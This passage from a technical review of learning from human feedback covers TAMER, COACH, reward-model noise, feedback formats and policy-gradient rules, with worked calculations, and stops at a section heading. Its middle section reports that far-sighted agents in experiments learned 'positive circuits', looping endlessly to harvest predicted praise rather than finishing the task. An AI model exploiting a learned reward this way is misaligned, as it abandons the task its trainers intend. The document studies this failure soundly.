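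The trainer in this example made no keying errors. Trainers often praise a familiar success less than a new one, and in the virtual-dog study their scores depended on how the agent had been behaving. Smaller updates would postpone the problem. If each update corrected only a tenth of the error, the robot would start to move after fourteen mild rewards instead of one, but it would also take longer to abandon actions that really were wrong.

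The trainer can correct this by punishing the forward movement. With the larger updates, the estimate for moving falls from 2 to −0.4 after a score of −1, and the robot stays again. But if the model shares features between situations, the punishment may also discourage the robot from moving when it sees only the cylinder, where the trainer wanted it to move.

The constructed test is convincing as an explanation because the robot consistently unlearned the behaviour, as the arithmetic predicts. The broader comparison is weaker evidence because MacGlashan and colleagues describe the outcomes without reporting how many times they tried each behaviour. The trainer had also helped to develop COACH and used strategies that suit it, such as reducing praise as the robot improved.

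### Looping and lock-in in Minecraft

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with neural networks in the video game Minecraft. They tested Deep COACH, their adaptation of COACH to a deep network, against Deep TAMER and a linear version of COACH. The agent saw only screen images and could move forward, turn left or turn right. Two of the researchers did all the training.

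In the easier task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Over five trials, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach it consistently after a few attempts, although Deep TAMER needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. In the harder task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. The researchers ran three trials of 500 steps each. Deep COACH learned to circle the room and almost always recovered from its occasional lapses. Deep TAMER stopped frequently on its way round, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

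Deep TAMER also fell into loops, turning left, then right, then left again. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the way it assigned scores to actions. Each score applied to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier, which is about seven actions at the reported rate of four a second. If the agent turned both ways within that time, a single score raised or lowered its estimates for both turns, so the feedback did little to separate them. The researchers don't give a cause for the irreversible forgetting. Deep TAMER stored all its feedback and kept retraining on it, so it can't have forgotten because old scores were lost. Old scores that no longer matched the trainer's current standards may have contributed.

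Linear COACH failed in another way, sometimes getting stuck on a single action that no amount of feedback could change. COACH has no reward model, so an agent can get stuck on one action without maximising an estimated reward. A likely reason is that this kind of learning rule scales the effect of a punishment by the probability of the other actions. If the agent chooses one action with probability 99.9 per cent, a punishment lowers its preference for that action by only 1/500 as much as it would at 50 per cent. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that the cause was the linear model's direct mapping from many image features to a few actions, but they didn't test this.

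Five trials of one task and three of the other are too few to establish how often each failure occurs. The trainers had designed Deep COACH and knew how it learned, and the researchers left a study with inexperienced trainers to future work. They also tuned the settings for all three methods informally.

### What greedy agents did well

Despite these failures, greedy agents learned some tasks quickly. In Knox and Stone's original experiments, nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The best comparable method without a human trainer cleared about 5 lines at that stage and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other methods learned nothing in their first hundred games but eventually did far better than TAMER. One averaged more than 580,000 lines after 3,000 games.

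Nineteen people also trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. On average, TAMER agents reached the top sooner than a conventional learning program tuned for quick progress. In the first five attempts, they also beat a version of that program tuned for 20 attempts, and after that the two were about equal. TAMER agents trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than this second version.

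The average for Tetris also hid large differences between trainers, at least in a later group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) mentions that eight of 27 people trained agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

Unlike the TurtleBot, the original Tetris agents showed no clear tendency to unlearn. Knox and Stone base this partly on training that one of them did, because most of the other trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. Stopping may have protected the agents, since their models then no longer changed. The slow pace also helped, because trainers could score individual actions when a Tetris agent made less than one decision a second, compared with about 30 for the TurtleBot.

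Warnell and colleagues had nine people each spend 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play the video game Bowling, after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Two widely used reinforcement learning programs failed to learn the game even with 50 to 100 million steps of practice. Linear TAMER also failed when it had to learn from screen images, so Deep TAMER's success depended on the neural network as well as on live feedback.

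Warnell and colleagues also found that assumptions about timing mattered. In Bowling, trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw that deserved the credit. Agents learned better when the program spread each score over the previous four seconds than when it concentrated the score on the most recent actions. In Minecraft, however, a shorter credit window had confused left and right turns.

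A greedy agent can also respond to its trainer at once. Deep TAMER updates its model as soon as a score arrives, so the trainer may see the effect on the next action. Arumugam and colleagues argue that this matters for learning as well as comfort. A trainer who sees no change will become frustrated, and one who must repeat the same correction many times will probably give up.

Greedy behaviour is also easier for a trainer to interpret. Deep COACH learns a probability for each action, and the theory behind its updates requires the agent to choose at random with those probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues instead made the agent always take the most probable action, because random choices would produce a jumble of movements that a trainer couldn't evaluate. They describe this as consistent with the original COACH, although the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues published draws its actions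 at random.

To keep Deep COACH responsive, Arumugam and colleagues also added a training term that keeps the action probabilities close to equal. A small update can then change which action is most probable. A greedy agent whose three actions have probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 per cent takes the first one every time, so it looks certain to the trainer, who cannot see that one wrong keypress could switch it to another.

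### Why looking further ahead is no simple cure

A myopic agent depends on the trainer to approve of every step. Letting the agent add up the rewards it expects in future is an alternative, but it runs into difficulty because people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could hardly play had mostly praised them.

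To see how praise can mislead a far-sighted agent, suppose the corridor robot can also step back from the button. The trainer gives +1 for a step towards the button and +1 for pressing it, which ends the task. Stepping back has an estimate of 0. A robot at the button can press it and collect 1, or step back and forth forever and collect 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With a discount factor γ, the endless loop is worth

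γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

The loop is worth more than the final press, which scores 1, whenever γ is above about 0.62. The loop is worth 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and almost 50 at γ = 0.99, and the trainer would have to score the final press higher than that to make it attractive. A myopic robot compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and 0, and presses the button. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. At γ = 1, a circuit that earns any net praise is worth an infinite amount, so the highest-scoring plan is never to finish.

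Knox and Stone tested this on the 19 reward models from Mountain Car. They kept each model fixed and had a learning program maximise the model's predictions under a range of discount factors, stopping each attempt after 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. All 19 collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, although they performed the task worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles.

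Those scores came from people who had trained myopic agents, and people might score a far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. The agent had to reach a goal in a 30-square maze, and training ended after it had done so five times or taken 300 steps. Success declined steadily as the discount factor rose. The drop from γ = 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7. With 7 to 10 people in each group, the experiment is good evidence against long horizons in this kind of task, but it doesn't show that a little foresight does harm.

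Trainers tried to adapt. Those who succeeded with far-sighted agents used proportionally more punishment in their feedback, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished.

Comparisons between clips of behaviour don't automatically avoid the problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people prefer a clip because its actions are closer to the best available ones. The fitted function is then the advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others, so an agent can maximise it greedily without looking ahead. If the agent instead treats these values as rewards and adds them up, no loop would have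 a positive total if the values were exact. But comparisons determine only differences. With clips of equal length, the data can't rule out a fit that gives ordinary steps positive values, and in such a fit a loop can have a positive total.

One way to remove the incentive to avoid the goal is to let rewards continue after the agent reaches it. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) changed the maze so that the agent returned to the start each time and kept collecting scores. Far-sighted agents with γ = 0.99 then succeeded about as often as myopic ones, and they learned more about the task. The researchers tested the agents that had reached the goal five times by starting them from each of ten squares that were off the best route. Of the 19 with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from every square. When the usual route was blocked, 9 of the 19 found another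 way, while none of the successful agents with γ below 0.9 did. The myopic corridor robot lacked this ability when a cabinet blocked its way.

The agent in this experiment could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. That is practical with 30 squares but not in most real tasks, so Knox and Stone also tested an agent that mostly updated the values of squares it could soon reach. This agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the agent that updated every square, and completed the training far less often.

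Their explanation is again the problem of the untried action. Every square began with a value of 0, and mostly positive feedback raised the values of the squares around the agent. Distant squares stayed at 0, so they looked worse than familiar ones and the agent had little reason to go there. This happened even though the rewards continued after the goal, which had solved the problem for the other agent.

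Sometimes an agent that was worse at maximising its reward did better at the task. When Knox and Stone added a pit near the start and let the task end at either the goal or the pit, the agent with limited updates did better than the one that updated everything, and the difference was significant on one of three measures. They suspect the agent with limited updates was less likely to discover the positive circuits. The result is tentative because the two groups had only 14 and 16 trainers.

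A common remedy for too little exploration is to start with high values everywhere, so that the agent is drawn to places it hasn't tried. Knox and Stone reject this for live training because an agent that explores thoroughly would spend a long time doing things the trainer has already discouraged, and would seem unable to learn. The reward model also changes with every few keypresses. Resetting the values to a high level each time would erase what the agent had learned, while setting them high only at the start would no longer encourage exploration by the time the trainer's scores changed.

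## Which ways of collecting feedback reduce the noise?

An accurate score from a trainer can still mislead the agent if the program attaches it to the wrong action. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the behaviour they are judging, and by then a fast robot is doing something else. A program can correct for this delay without extra input from the trainer. Other remedies change the question people answer or how the program uses their answers.

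### Matching a score to the action that earned it

TAMER and Deep TAMER both start from an assumed distribution of delays, which gives the probability of each possible reaction time. For a score that arrives at time t, an action that began at time s and ended at time e gets the weight

w = probability that the delay is between t − e and t − s

Suppose every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The corridor robot waits, steps forward and turns, taking 0.3 seconds for each, and a score of +1 arrives just as the turn ends. The score must refer to something that happened 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. The wait takes up 0.2 seconds of that interval, the step 0.3 and the turn 0.1, so their weights are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

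The two methods use these weights differently. TAMER compares the score with the weighted sum of its predictions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately:

TAMER: [h − Σ wⱼ × Ĥⱼ]²

Deep TAMER: Σ wⱼ × [Ĥⱼ − h]²

If the robot currently predicts 2 for stepping and 0 for the other two actions, the weighted sum is exactly 1. TAMER finds no error and changes nothing. Deep TAMER finds an error in all three predictions. If each update corrects a tenth of the weighted error, the predictions change as follows:

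| Action | Weight | Prediction before | After a Deep TAMER update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1/3 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Step forward | 1/2 | 2 | 1.95 |
| Turn | 1/6 | 0 | 0.017 |

Warnell and colleagues expected the separate comparison to match people's intentions better, because a score applies to individual actions. They didn't test the two losses against each other. The separate comparison has a drawback if each score is really about only one of the actions. An action with weight w then receives its own scores a fraction w of the time and its neighbours' scores otherwise, so its prediction settles at

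w × (its own value) + (1 − w) × (its neighbours' average value)

If all actions have similar neighbours, this shrinks the gaps between them but keeps their order. With seven equally weighted actions in the window, the gaps shrink to a seventh. Each action also collects seven times as many scores, which reduces the noise by a factor of √7. Relative to the noise, the gaps are still √7 times smaller than with perfect timing, so the trainer would need about seven times as many scores to compensate. The problem is worse for an action that usually follows a good one, because it gets undeserved credit that more feedback won't remove.

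If the window for assigning feedback to earlier actions is too short, it can miss the right action, such as a throw in Bowling that trainers score two to four seconds later. Deep TAMER's standard setting treats all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely, so actions taken two to four seconds before the feedback get 53 per cent of the credit. A gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested has an average delay of 0.56 seconds and gives those actions less than 1 per cent. This explains why agents learned better with the longer window. The best window depends on what the trainer is waiting to see, so a designer should measure the delay for each task.

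### Replaying stored feedback

Deep TAMER stores every score together with the actions it might refer to. It updates the model when a score arrives, and also at regular intervals using random samples from the store. In every 100 time steps of Bowling, trainers gave about four scores and the program made about ten further updates from stored scores. The original TAMER learned from each action only once.

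Replay adds no new information, but it makes better use of the old. If a program corrects a tenth of the error after each score and then discards the score, recent scores always dominate. The variance of its estimate never falls below

0.1 / (2 − 0.1) × σ² ≈ σ² / 19

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. The estimate is therefore no more precise than an average of 19 scores, even after a thousand. Replaying all the scores brings the estimate closer to their overall average, which keeps improving as σ/√n. But this average gives the trainer's old standards as much weight as the current ones, so replay helps with random errors and can hurt when standards change. A large network may also fit a mistaken keypress more closely each time it sees it.

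### Good/bad labels, numbers and the STEADY filter

A good/bad label doesn't record how good or bad the behaviour was. People repeat labels more consistently than numbers only if small differences between repeated numerical ratings count as errors. Giving numbers takes little extra effort. In the study by Yu and colleagues, workers took an average of 29 minutes 56 seconds with numbers and 29 minutes 22 seconds with labels.

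Numbers are harder for a program to interpret, because trainers disagree about where "good" begins. The STEADY filter estimates this point separately for each trainer:

1. It collects the first 20 scores and splits them at their average into a positive and a negative group.
2. For each new score, it calculates how far apart the groups would be with the score in either one, and chooses the group that leaves them further apart. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. When the groups don't overlap, this is simply the difference between their averages.
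3. It gives the score a weight. A score on the side of its group's average facing away from the other group gets a weight above 1, and a score on the near side gets less.
4. If the new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, the filter normally moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group, to separate them more clearly.
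5. It replaces the original score with the weight, using a plus sign for the positive group and a minus sign for the negative one.

If a trainer's positive group is {7, 8, 9} and negative group is {2, 3, 4}, a new score of 6 counts as positive, because adding it to the positive group leaves the averages 4.5 points apart and adding it to the negative group leaves them 4.25 apart. For a more generous trainer with groups {8, 9, 10} and {5, 6, 7}, even a 7 counts as negative, because the averages end up 2.75 points apart if it joins the negative group and 2.5 if it joins the positive one. Under the published formula for the weight, a score between the two averages gets more weight as it approaches the other group, which seems to be the reverse of what the researchers intended.

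Yu and colleagues used the feedback from their button-pressing study to train TAMER agents, one for each worker and method, and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. The possible return ranged from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY earned on average 4.22 more than those trained with good/bad labels and 5.12 more than those trained with raw scores. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers subtracted 5 from the raw scores to allow negative values, because TAMER does badly without negative feedback.

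One possible reason is that an untrained model usually predicts about 0 for actions nobody has scored. Adding a constant to every score is harmless only when the agent has scores for all of its options. The clips covered at most 100 of the robot's 3,500 combinations of state and action, so if a generous trainer's scores nearly all stay above 0, a bad action that was scored can rank above a good one that wasn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler filter that compared each score with the average of the last 20 also adapted to the trainer, and STEADY beat it by even more, 6.07. Yu and colleagues didn't test the grouping and the weights separately, so it is unclear which part of STEADY helps. They also tested it on only one simple task, and the trainers scored recorded clips, so they never saw an agent respond to their scores.

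### Turning live scores into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) handles changing standards differently, by converting each trainer's live scores into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart. It builds on GUIDE, an earlier system Ji and Chen had both worked on, in which a person continuously rates an agent between −1 and 1 while it learns. When the person leaves, a reward model fitted to those ratings takes over. Pref-GUIDE changes only how the program fits this model.

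The program moves a window of ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, along the recording. Each window contains 45 pairs of short clips, and in each pair the clip with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range (0.1 points), the program records a tie. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Ten minutes of feedback contain 1,200 scores and yield 10,755 different pairs. These pairs are not independent, because one careless score affects every pair it appears in.

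A second version, called Voting, combines 50 evaluators. It first fits a separate model to each person's comparisons. For each pair of clips, each model votes for the clip it scores higher, or gives each clip half a vote if the scores are about equal. The share of votes becomes the label for a final model. If 35 models score clip A higher, 10 score clip B higher and 5 score them about equally, A's label is (35 + 2.5)/50 = 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that label corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. A large difference therefore reflects wide agreement rather than strong preference, so fifty people who all slightly prefer A will produce a larger difference than a divided group with strong feelings.

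Ji and Chen tested the models on three video games, using feedback from the 50 evaluators. They reported results for all 50 and for the 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests, whose guidance had produced better agents in earlier work.

- In Bowling, the single-evaluator version did better than GUIDE with feedback from the top 15. Voting did better still, although a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons beat it.
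- In Find Treasure, the single-evaluator version beat GUIDE with the top 15 but fell slightly below it with all 50. Voting beat both, and also beat a reward that experts had designed by hand.
- In Hide and Seek, the single-evaluator version again beat GUIDE with the top 15, and Voting again beat the experts' reward.

Removing either the short window or the tie rule made the agents noticeably worse. The agents learned with conventional reinforcement learning instead of TAMER's greedy rule. The results therefore show that the reward models were more useful for training, but they don't show how a greedy agent would perform with them.

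Ji and Chen suggest that voting filters out noise from weaker evaluators, but going by their count of the votes, these evaluators' models do not seem to have been much worse than the others. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30 per cent of the group and supplied 29 to 30 per cent of the winning votes in each of the three games. Much noisier models should have been on the winning side less often.

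### What a comparison cancels

A simple formula shows which errors this method removes. Suppose a trainer's score for clip x at time t is

h = r(x) + c + g(t) + b(x) + e

Here r is the true reward, c is the trainer's constant generosity, g is a slow drift in standards, b is a bias towards particular behaviour, and e is random error. The difference between two scores is

[r(x₁) − r(x₂)] + [g(t₁) − g(t₂)] + [b(x₁) − b(x₂)] + [e₁ − e₂]

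The constant c disappears, and so does nearly all of the drift if the clips are close together in time. A trainer who becomes 0.5 points more generous over ten minutes shifts by less than 0.004 points between the first and last scores in a window. The shift would be 0.25 points between clips five minutes apart.

When one score is subtracted from another, their random errors don't cancel, so the difference is noisier than either score by a factor of √2. With errors of 0.2 points per score and a true difference of 0.1, the program would rank the worse clip higher 36 per cent of the time. The tie rule reduces this to 24 per cent but turns 26 per cent of the pairs into ties. A person who watches both clips side by side makes one judgement, which may contain less error than two separate scores.

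Comparing clips or having evaluators vote also leaves bias towards particular behaviour in place. If the camera hides the robot's hand, trainers will misjudge missed presses whether they score clips or compare them, and voting won't help if every evaluator has the same view.

Behaviour doesn't change much within a five-second window, so the clips in a pair often have similar true rewards and random error can easily reverse their order. A longer window would include larger differences but also more drift. Ji and Chen used the same window and tie margin for everyone, and suggest that adjusting them to each person might work better.

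### A slider between two options

An ordinary comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one option to a strong preference for the other. They assume that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until that difference reaches a threshold, beyond which the person pushes the slider all the way to the end. The program estimates this threshold for each person and treats errors in the slider's position as normally distributed.

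A choice of A over B shows only that A's reward is at least as high as B's. Without noise, a slider position between the two ends gives the exact difference in reward, in the person's own units, so it rules out many more possible reward functions than a choice does.

In a driving simulation with ten features, 20 slider answers produced better estimates of the feature weights than 20 choices that also allowed "about equal". The researchers scored how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. When the program picked the most informative questions, the score rose from 0.77 with choices to 0.86 with the slider according to the main text, or from 0.79 to 0.90 according to the appendix. Behaviour improved much less. The best route according to the choices already earned about 97 per cent of the possible reward, and the slider raised this to 100 per cent.

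Wilde and colleagues then asked people to teach a robot to serve a drink, with ten questions for each method. They tested how well each fitted model predicted the person's answers to ten new slider questions, using log-likelihood, which is higher for better predictions. With randomly chosen questions and 18 participants, the log-likelihood was −36.2 for the slider and −51.2 for choices. With informative questions and 14 participants, it was −28.8 and −46.0. Both differences were highly significant, but the predictions were still poor. If the researchers used natural logarithms, giving equal probability to all 21 slider positions would score −30.4, better than three of the four results. The slider's noise in these studies was also more than three times as large as in the main simulation, and Wilde and colleagues say their model of how people use the slider may be wrong.

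Better predictions didn't clearly lead to better behaviour. When the questions were random, people rated the robot's behaviour 3.6 out of 5 with the slider and 3.9 with choices. When the questions were informative, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. Neither difference was significant. Ten choices may have been enough to find a good way to serve a drink, in which case the extra precision only improved the ranking of options the robot would never pick. People found choices easier to make, rating them 4.5 and 4.6 for ease on average, against 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider.

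### Correcting labels with a small clean set

None of these formats removes the bias that arises when people make more mistakes on some answers than on others. CleanRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, estimates the mistakes and reverses their average effect. With μ and ν again the flip rates for positive and negative labels, the program replaces each observed label r, which is 1 or 0, with

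(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

In the earlier example, answer A had an observed approval rate of 0.62 with 30 per cent of its labels flipped, and answer B had 0.68 with 5 per cent flipped. The correction gives (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.8 for A and (0.68 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.7 for B, which correctly ranks A above B. But it also increases the noise, so it needs plenty of labels. A positive label for A now counts as 1.75 and a negative one as −0.75, which puts them 2.5 times as far apart as before and makes their variance 6.25 times as large.

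The flip rates are unknown and generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone. Pan and colleagues set aside a set of trusted labels equal in size to 5 per cent of the training data. They train a small network to predict both flip rates for every answer, and adjust it until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels of similar answers. A reward model then learns from a loss that applies the same correction. If the predicted flip rates are right, this loss equals, on average, the loss on error-free labels.

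The table shows how well the resulting models predicted error-free labels on three public datasets. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. TrainRef was the best of the 20 other correction methods by this measure.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
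| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the flip rate vary between answers accounts for most of the gain over using a single rate. CleanRM had the lowest mean squared error, but several other methods had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train a language model, Qwen3-8B. Its safety score on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, was 0.665 without the correction and 0.794 with it.

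The label errors in these tests were artificial, and real ones may follow patterns that are harder to learn from a small sample. The method also treats the trusted labels as correct, so any bias the experts share will pass into the reward model. It works only with good/bad labels for single answers, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between answers to future work.

### Repeating labels or labelling new cases

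A designer with a fixed budget must decide whether to collect several labels for each case or to label more cases once. The following calculation is original, and assumes a simple model that learns from features. Each case's true value differs from what the features can predict by a random amount with variance τ², and each label adds an independent error with variance σ². Preparing a new case costs as much as c labels. With a budget worth B labels and k labels for each case, the designer can afford B/(c + k) cases, and the variance of the model's predictions is proportional to

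(τ² + σ²/k) × (c + k) / B

If new cases are free, c is 0 and the expression becomes (kτ² + σ²)/B, which is smallest when each case is labelled once (k = 1). A second label for the same case reduces only the label error, while a label for a new case also reduces the error from differences between cases. With σ = 22 and τ = 10, labelling each case four times gives a variance 51 per cent higher than labelling four times as many cases once. Language models can produce new answers very cheaply, which favours labelling new cases over relabelling old ones.

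Repeated labels become worthwhile when new cases are expensive, for example if someone has to set up a robot and record it. The best number of labels per case is then about

k = (σ/τ) × √c

If preparing a case costs as much as four labels, this gives 4.4 labels per case. Using four would reduce the variance by 39 per cent compared with using one. The repeated labels should come from different people where possible, because one person's errors are often correlated.

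The best way to collect feedback also changes when the agent has only a few actions to choose from. The robot with ten actions doesn't need to know about other actions, and sixteen scores for each uncertain action almost eliminated its mistakes. A greedy agent benefits most from repeated scores for the few actions that could plausibly be the best, because more scores for a clearly bad action won't change what the agent does.

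Collecting more than one label for some cases also helps measure the noise. With one label per case, a designer can't tell whether a surprising label is a mistake or a real feature of the case. Pan and colleagues suggest repeated labelling or expert checks as sources for their trusted set. If people label answers wrongly 17 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five labels is wrong only 3.7 per cent of the time. Using five labels instead of one for 5 per cent of the answers raises the total number of labels by 20 per cent. If labellers are likely to make the same mistake, a majority vote would confirm it, so expert checks may be a better use of that money.

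## Which learning rules cope better with noisy feedback?

A greedy agent can switch to a different action after one mistaken score. Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions in small steps, so when each score has a fresh error, errors in opposite directions partly cancel over many scores. This helps much less when the scores come from a fixed reward model, which repeats the same error every time it scores the same answer.

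### The policy gradient

Suppose the corridor robot is near the button and can wait or step forward. It has no predicted scores. It stores one adjustable number θ for each action and chooses at random, with probabilities

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b)

When the robot takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, the program changes the numbers by

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The learning rate α sets the step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. Praise moves θ in that direction and punishment moves it the opposite way. If f measures the action's value, the average update points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

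With two equally likely actions and α = 0.1, a mistaken +1 for waiting raises its probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent. A correct −1 the next time the robot waits brings it back to almost exactly 50. Under greedy selection, a mistake that ranks waiting slightly above the other action makes the robot wait every time until the trainer corrects the mistake.

Over n scores, the effect of the true feedback grows in proportion to n, while the effect of independent errors grows only with √n. If a trainer gives +1 or −1 and gets a fraction q of the labels wrong, the average label is (1 − 2q) times the right one. The average update is still in the right direction but smaller, so the robot needs roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many scores for the same reliability. It needs about twice as many if one label in seven is wrong, and 25 times as many if 40 per cent are wrong.

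TAMER's regression averages errors too, but before the average is reliable, a greedy agent commits to the action with the highest estimate and stops collecting scores for the others. A policy-gradient agent keeps trying the alternatives, although this protection fades as its policy becomes more certain. Stray keypresses then do little harm, but a bad habit is also hard to correct, which may be why linear COACH sometimes got stuck on one action in Minecraft.

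### Subtracting a baseline

The choice of action adds randomness even when the feedback is exact. Suppose two equally likely actions are worth 11 and 10, and one number θ controls the probability of the first. The gradient ∇ log π is then +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second.

| Action taken | Reward | Gradient sample | Sample after subtracting 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
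| Second | 10 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the subtraction, the program makes a large step in a direction that depends on which action the robot happened to take. The small useful signal, 0.25, shows up only after many samples. Subtracting 10.5, called a baseline, gives the right step every time.

The baseline doesn't change the average because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, the average effect of subtracting any constant b is

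Σ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × ∇ Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The baseline may differ between states, but it must not depend on the action the agent has just taken.

A baseline can't remove errors in the feedback itself. If each reward in the example also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the samples with the baseline have a standard deviation of 1 around their average of 0.25. The robot still needs 64 samples to reduce the typical error to half that average. Without the baseline, it would need about 29 times as many.

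### COACH treats the trainer as the critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse each result was than expected. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) replaces the critic with a human trainer's feedback. Its basic update is the policy-gradient rule above, with f as the trainer's score.

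The convergence argument that MacGlashan and colleagues give requires the average feedback for an action to equal

Q(s, a) − v(s)

where Q is the action's value under the agent's current policy and v can be any function of the state alone. This is the baseline result again. A trainer may score actions by their full value or by their advantage, and the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, meaning that no small change would raise the expected return. A better policy may exist further away. Trainers who give the advantage have in effect already subtracted the baseline, so their feedback also produces less variable updates.

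The advantage allows a trainer to reward an action early in training and punish the same action later. If three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. A regression model would treat these scores as contradictory measurements of one quantity. Under COACH, the early praise moves the agent off the worst action, and the later punishment moves it off the middle one.

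The trainer can't see the agent's probabilities and has to judge them from its behaviour. If the trainer consistently misjudges them, the feedback no longer averages to the advantage, and the convergence result doesn't apply.

### What an eligibility trace trades

A score often concerns several actions, or one that the agent took a moment ago. COACH therefore keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of the directions for recent actions in which older ones fade:

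e ← λ × e + ∇ log π(a | s), then θ ← θ + α × f × e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly credit fades. On the TurtleBot, the researchers used λ = 0.95 for ordinary scores, which halved the credit every 0.45 seconds, and λ = 0.9999 for scores of +4.

A short trace may miss the action that earned the score, while a long trace also credits many unrelated actions. If the directions for different actions are unrelated and about equally large, the variance of an update is 1/(1 − λ²) times the variance from crediting a single action. This factor is about 10 for λ = 0.95 and 5,000 for λ = 0.9999. If the trainer's scores are exact advantages and the program knows which action each one concerns, the extra credit is pure noise, because later advantages average zero whatever the agent did earlier. The long trace is essential if the scores are immediate rewards, because only the trace connects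 an early action to its later consequences.

### Which kinds of feedback lead to a good policy?

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked how COACH behaves when nobody knows in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. The feedback could be the immediate reward, the advantage, or "policy feedback", which is 1 if the action is the one the trainer wants and 0 otherwise.

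They found that the original COACH can learn the wrong behaviour because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left to collect 4 and then 10, or right to collect 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH always learns to go left when the trainer gives immediate rewards, as if γ were 1. TAMER has the opposite fault and always goes right because it compares only the immediate rewards, 4 and 10.

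Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, sums the directions for all actions since the start of the attempt and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They prove that under all three kinds of feedback it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy could still improve. TAMER handles policy feedback well without such a correction if it explores enough. With advantage feedback, the best action in each state still has the highest value, but TAMER's model has to track the values as they change.

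| Feedback | E-COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Converges | Fails when good actions pay off later |
| Policy feedback | Converges | Succeeds with enough exploration |
| Advantage | Converges | No proof; depends on tracking the changes |

In a simulated 10 by 10 grid, E-COACH did well under all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages, although Shah and colleagues mention other experiments in which it handled advantages well. They also cite evidence that people rarely give immediate rewards, so TAMER's clearest failure may be uncommon with human trainers.

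The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer. Independent errors that average to zero would leave the expected updates unchanged, but convergence under real human noise would need a separate proof.

The proof for policy feedback also assumes that correct actions earn 1 forever. That isn't true of the corridor robot, whose task ends when it presses the button. E-COACH therefore has the same problem with positive circuits as other far-sighted agents, and could learn to avoid the button.

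### Replay and entropy in Deep COACH

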